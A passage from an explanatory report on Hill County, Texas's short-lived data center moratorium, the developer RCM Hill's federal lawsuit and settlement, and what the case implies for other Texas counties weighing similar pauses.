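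In one respect, project review is riskier for the county than a moratorium would have been. A ruling against a moratorium would have left the county's concept plan requirement in place, but if a judge agrees with Hughes that the county can't require concept plans, the county loses the process it has used to question every one of these projects. Pacifico's suit could produce such a ruling, depending on how broadly the court reads the company's claim about county power.

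The delays may leave some of the disputes to a different commissioners court. Massingill did not seek reelection. Mark Lowrey, who ran unopposed to succeed him, calls himself "a solid no" on data centers and takes office in January 2027. If the commissioners from Eagle's and Samuelson's precincts still oppose the projects then, Lowrey would give them a third vote.

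## Hill County's moratorium and the lawsuit that ended it

On May 12, 2026, Hill County's commissioners voted 3–2 for a data center moratorium, which lasted 23 days. Hood County had twice rejected the same kind of moratorium. Hill County has about 35,000 people and lies some 55 miles south of Fort Worth. The Texas Tribune reported that the county was apparently the first in Texas to pause data centers.

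### The vote of May 12

Commissioner Jim Holcomb proposed the moratorium and Larry Crumpton supported it. Scotty Hawkins and Martin Lake voted no, and County Judge Shane Brassell broke the tie in its favor, according to the local newspaper Lakelander. Residents had spoken for nearly four hours, many of them about water and fire danger in places that rely on volunteer fire departments.

The order halted new data centers larger than 1,000 square feet, along with large battery storage and power generation projects, in the unincorporated parts of the county. Many houses are larger than 1,000 square feet, so the limit exempted practically no data center. The halt would last up to 12 months, or until the county adopted new infrastructure and safety standards. The order exempted farms, land inside cities and existing projects, including a 2,000-acre site near Hubbard where a company called Nexus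 was already building.

Under Hood County's draft, staff would have stopped accepting applications. Hill County had no comparable review to suspend, so its order barred companies from starting construction. Barring construction required more legal authority than delaying the county's own reviews, and Hill County already had less authority than Hood County.

Holcomb called the pause "a public health and public safety matter". Commissioners wanted time to study the effects on roads, drainage, groundwater and emergency services. Brassell told the Tribune he knew of at least eight planned data centers, but only by word of mouth, because developers don't have to tell the county about their plans. The county had a good practical reason for a study, but its public health justification for the pause had the same legal weakness as Franklin County's solar moratorium, since the 2023 state opinion concluded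 that counties may enforce health laws but not make them.

County Attorney David Holmes told the commissioners that the opinion was "very analogous" and that he did not believe they had the authority to adopt the order. He pointed out that even a city, which has more power, could impose at most two three-month moratoriums. He predicted lawsuits from developers and perhaps from the attorney general.

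The supporters barely disputed this. Brassell said of the proposal, "it's illegal," and Holcomb said, "it's against the law," according to RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026), which began the lawsuit. Both then voted for it, mainly to get the state's attention. Brassell called the vote "a shot across the bow," and Holcomb told the Tribune he hoped state leaders would take it as "a plea for help." Hawkins also wanted to stop the data centers but voted no because he thought the moratorium was illegal.

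### RCM Hill's lawsuit

RCM Hill, a Texas company that develops sites for data centers, demanded a repeal the day after the vote and gave the county until May 20. On May 27 it sued the county, Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton in the Waco division of the federal court for the Western District of Texas. (Goldenstein placed the suit in Austin.)

The company was planning a 1,235-megawatt data center called Project Aquila. Between April 2025 and January 2026 it had signed contracts with four landowners for the right to buy more than 800 acres for more than $80 million. That is roughly $100,000 an acre for farmland that the county appraisal district mostly valued at $7,100 an acre. RCM Hill had not yet bought the land, and it said it had spent nearly $1 million so far.

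It had also checked with the county first. Brassell had stated in a signed letter that Hill County had no zoning plan and required no building permit, only a septic permit.

The moratorium most urgently threatened the company's place in line for electricity. The state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was preparing a one-time study called Batch Zero to decide how much power large projects could have and what new transmission they needed. On the day of the county's vote, RCM Hill learned that ERCOT had approved the technical studies that made Project Aquila eligible. To stay eligible, a developer had to attest either that it had every discretionary approval a local government required or that it needed none.

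With Brassell's letter, RCM Hill could attest that it needed none. The moratorium took that option away, because the order let commissioners grant waivers and so created a discretionary approval that the company did not have. RCM Hill cited three deadlines:

- July 10, for giving its attestations to the local utility;
- July 24, for the utility to pass them on to ERCOT and for the company to post a deposit of $61.75 million;
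- August 7, for ERCOT to classify each project.

The company argued that if it missed them, it would have to wait for a later study, which would delay the project by a year or more. In another passage it put the delay at roughly two years. It also said that talks with tenants and investors had stopped once the moratorium made national news.

So a county order could seriously harm a project that was still far from construction. A company that still had to buy its land might lose little from a one-year halt on building, but it could lose the project if it missed an ERCOT deadline in July.

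News reports generally described the suit as seeking $100 million. In the complaint, RCM Hill claimed that the moratorium exposed the county and its taxpayers to liabilities and damages "in excess of $100 million", but gave no calculation for that figure, which was more than a hundred times what the company had spent. To recover close to that amount, RCM Hill would have had to prove the value of a data center that it had not financed, leased or started to build.

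In Public Citizen's *Data Center Developer Uses Courts to Bully Hill County*, Adrian Shelley, the group's Texas director, called the suit a "bullying tactic" and blamed state leaders for leaving counties to fend for themselves. The size of the claim put pressure on a small county, but the company also had a real deadline and had asked for a repeal before it sued.

### How a temporary pause can cost a county money

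When a county exceeds its powers, a court can declare its order void and forbid officials to enforce it. Two of RCM Hill's seven claims asked for this kind of relief. A county does not usually owe damages just for exceeding its powers. *Machines Fight Back* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, calls the county's lack of authority "perhaps the strongest line of attack" for developers in Texas.

The company based its claim for money on constitutional rights. A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue local governments that violate those rights, and a plaintiff who wins can also recover legal fees.

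RCM Hill mainly argued that the moratorium had taken its property without compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court recognizes two ways a regulation can do this. Under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a rule that leaves land with no economically beneficial use is nearly always a taking. In other cases, judges apply *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978) and weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action.

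The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) that temporarily barring all use of land is not automatically a taking. The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. The justices in the majority reasoned that the value of land includes its future use, so a temporary ban does not make the land worthless. They also worried that automatic compensation would push planners into hasty decisions. A moratorium can still be a taking, but judges must decide that by weighing the *Penn Central* factors. The majority added that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

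Hill County's maximum of 12 months was right at that mark, although the justices did not make a year a safe limit.

RCM Hill argued that the moratorium's limited length did not matter, citing *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. County of Los Angeles* (1987). In that case the Supreme Court held that a government must pay for the time a taking was in effect, even if it later withdraws the regulation. Hill County therefore could not have escaped all liability for a taking by repealing its order, but RCM Hill still had to show that the moratorium was a taking.

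The claim of a total loss was weak. By the company's own account, the land was still worth about $7,100 an acre as farmland, or $5.7 million for 800 acres. RCM Hill replied that only a data center justified the price it had agreed to pay. Under that test, a buyer could turn almost any restriction into a taking by paying enough for the land.

The *Penn Central* claim was stronger. RCM Hill had the judge's letter, the moratorium singled out a few industries, and losing its place in Batch Zero would have harmed the company severely. But the letter described the county's rules at the time and did not promise that they would stay the same, and the county repealed the moratorium five weeks before the first ERCOT deadline. Because the pause lasted 23 days and the company missed no deadline because of it, it would probably not have been a taking, or would have justified only a small award. RCM Hill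 also sued under the takings clause of the Texas Constitution, which courts apply in a similar way.

The takings claims were also hard to reconcile with the argument that the order was void. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that compensation is for government action that is otherwise proper, and that paying compensation does not make an action lawful if it is impermissible for another reason, such as violating due process. RCM Hill argued that it could win on both grounds because it was harmed whether or not the county had the power to adopt the order.

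RCM Hill's due process claim relied on the commissioners' public admissions that the moratorium was illegal. The company had to show that the county acted arbitrarily, and it argued that knowingly adopting an illegal order "shocks the conscience". That standard is hard to meet, but officials rarely say in public that a measure is illegal and then vote for it, so the claim was stronger than it would have been against a county that had misread an unclear statute. The company also brought the claim against Brassell, Holcomb and Crumpton personally, while conceding that legislative immunity might protect their votes.

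RCM Hill's last claim was that the moratorium interfered with existing contracts and applied retroactively, both of which the Texas Constitution forbids. On this claim, it asked for court orders and its costs.

### The repeal and the settlement

On June 4, eight days after the company sued, the commissioners voted unanimously to rescind the moratorium. They said they wanted to protect taxpayers, according to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026).

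Hill County replaced the moratorium with a checklist for major industrial projects. Developers must report their expected water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and new rules require notice to nearby residents and the local media. Brassell told Goldenstein that the checklist drew its authority from various state statutes and was on firmer legal ground, but K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) noted that questions remained about the county's authority for the new process. A request for information is certainly easier to defend than a ban on construction, but it is also easier to ignore, because a county that requires no building permit has little to withhold from a developer who doesn't comply.

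The suit continued after the repeal. Holmes said on June 9 that the county had hoped for a quick dismissal but that RCM Hill had given no sign of dropping the case, according to Lakelander's *Federal suit moves forward despite county reversal* (2026).

By mid-July RCM Hill had withdrawn its lawsuit. According to KXXV's *Data center developer drops lawsuit after U turn by Hill County*, the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward the company's legal fees, and Brassell said the money would come from a contingency fund without any cut in services. The payment is about $3 per resident, and a thousandth of the $100 million in the headlines. RCM Hill was still proposing its data center near Hillsboro.

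The lawsuit ended without a reported ruling on whether a Texas county may impose a moratorium. K&L Gates wrote that the county's quick retreat "appears to validate the suit's premise" that counties lack broad authority to halt projects. The premise is probably right for Hill County, but the retreat is poor evidence for it, because a county facing a $100 million claim has good reason to settle even if it expects to win. If the federal judge had ruled, his reading of Texas law would not have bound state courts.

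In June, Brassell called the moratorium a success. He told Goldenstein that some less desirable projects, whose developers were "maybe not the most honest", had left the county, and that the pause had allowed time to write the checklist. After the settlement he was gloomier, telling KXXV that the suit "still feels like a loss in many ways". He still thought the county had gained something, because the fight had revealed several projects it had not known about and drawn state and national attention.

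The claim about discovering projects is believable, because Lakelander reported that companies began calling as soon as the moratorium appeared on the agenda. But that means the county learned much of this before it voted, so a public hearing might have been enough. Brassell did not name the projects that left, so it is hard to judge whether the moratorium drove them away.

### Robert Paterson's two assessments

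Paterson, the University of Texas land use professor, told the Tribune in May that Hill County was on "good grounds" legally. He cited the moratorium's end date and the county leaders' explanation of why they needed to study the risks to health and safety.

By mid-June he expected no other county to try. "You basically just get clubbed with a ridiculous amount of money," he told Texas Standard.

The two assessments are compatible, because the second is about the cost of being sued and does not concede that the county would have lost. But his first assessment was too favorable. An end date and a good reason help a government defend a moratorium as reasonable, which matters under *Tahoe-Sierra*, but they do not give a county authority it otherwise lacks. His prediction about other counties also proved wrong within six weeks.

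### Van Zandt County and the pauses since June

Van Zandt County, east of Dallas, adopted its own moratorium three months before Hill County did. On February 11, the day after Hood County's first vote, Van Zandt's commissioners unanimously paused nine battery storage and seven solar projects until Paxton investigated their effects, according to KTBB's *Lithium storage on hold* (2026). The order also covered wind power but not data centers.

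The commissioners' reasons were fire risk and national security. The county's fire marshal and district attorney had sought a restraining order at one battery site, Amador, after tests raised concerns about thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which an overheating battery can catch fire. Supporters also objected to batteries from CATL, a Chinese manufacturer that Paxton was already investigating. Commissioner Cliff Williams disputed the claim that the county could do nothing, arguing that the pause relied on existing tools, including health and safety codes, fire standards and the state's infrastructure protection law, Texas Scorecard reported.

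This was a better legal argument than Hill County's. The 2023 opinion left open the possibility that a county could enforce a specific, existing health law, and a fire code is much closer to that than a general concern about public health. But a fire code supports action against a site that violates it. It is hard to see how it could justify stopping every solar farm and wind turbine in the county before anyone has inspected them.

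No prominent reports of a lawsuit against the Van Zandt moratorium, or of its repeal, had appeared by early December. After Hill County settled, a Hillsboro resident, Linda Pauley, told KXXV that her county could have avoided the dispute by copying Van Zandt's order. That is doubtful, because RCM Hill could still have made the same argument about county power and missed the same deadlines. Van Zandt may not have been sued only because no company there had as much to lose in the next few weeks.

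Since June at least one more county has adopted a moratorium. On July 27 the commissioners of Austin County, a rural county of about 30,000 people west of Houston that does not include the city of Austin, unanimously paused AI data centers and battery storage, according to The Sealy News' *Austin County approves moratorium on AI data centers, battery storage* (2026). The policy-tracking firm MultiState says the pause is meant to give the county time to evaluate how such facilities would affect local life. Again, there were no prominent reports of a legal challenge.

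Timing may have helped Austin County, because Governor Abbott halted new grid connections about a week after the county's vote. Hunt and McAfee reported that the grid operator expected the accompanying audit to cover 250 to 300 projects and take several months. While the halt lasts, a developer who needs grid power will have trouble proving that the county's moratorium delayed the project.

The threat of litigation deterred other counties. Tom Green County in West Texas dropped its planned moratorium because of the Hill County suit, according to MultiState. Hays County had already backed off in February, when one of its lawyers, Chase Young, told commissioners that if they finished at 3:00, "we'd be sued by 4:00".

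Hunt and McAfee link the legal risk in both Hays and Hill counties to House Bill 2127, the "Death Star" law. RCM Hill argued more basically that no one had given the county the power to impose a moratorium, and its seven claims did not depend on House Bill 2127.

### What Hill County's experience means for Hood County

Hill County's case was the easiest kind for a developer to win. RCM Hill wrote that the county had not identified a statute that implied the power to impose a moratorium, and that a plausible argument for the moratorium was "difficult, if not impossible, to conceive." Hood County's draft order, by contrast, cited Subchapter K throughout, so a judge would have had to interpret that statute and might still have found that it did not authorize a pause.

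Hood County would also have had stronger defenses against some of the claims for money. Its proposed pause was half as long as Hill County's and exempted complete applications already on file. The draft set deadlines and standards for waivers, whereas RCM Hill complained that Hill County's order had no real waiver procedure. Developers in Hood County already needed the county's approval, so they could not have claimed, as RCM Hill did, that the county had suddenly created a review process where none existed. Eagle, who proposed the pause, argued that the law was unclear rather than announcing that he was breaking it.

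The grid deadlines would have been a problem in Hood County too, because all three ERCOT dates that RCM Hill cited fell before August 10, when the county's pause would have ended. A developer whose plan the county had returned in March could have argued that it couldn't get a required approval in time for Batch Zero. Commissioners probably weren't considering this in February, when most of the debate about cost concerned legal fees.

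Andrews and Massingill were right that a moratorium could quickly bring a lawsuit. Hill County was sued 15 days after its vote. But giving up early cost the county $100,000 plus whatever it spent on its own lawyers, far less than the claims suggested. Fighting on would have cost more, and Eagle's hope of getting an answer from a court depended on a county willing to keep fighting.
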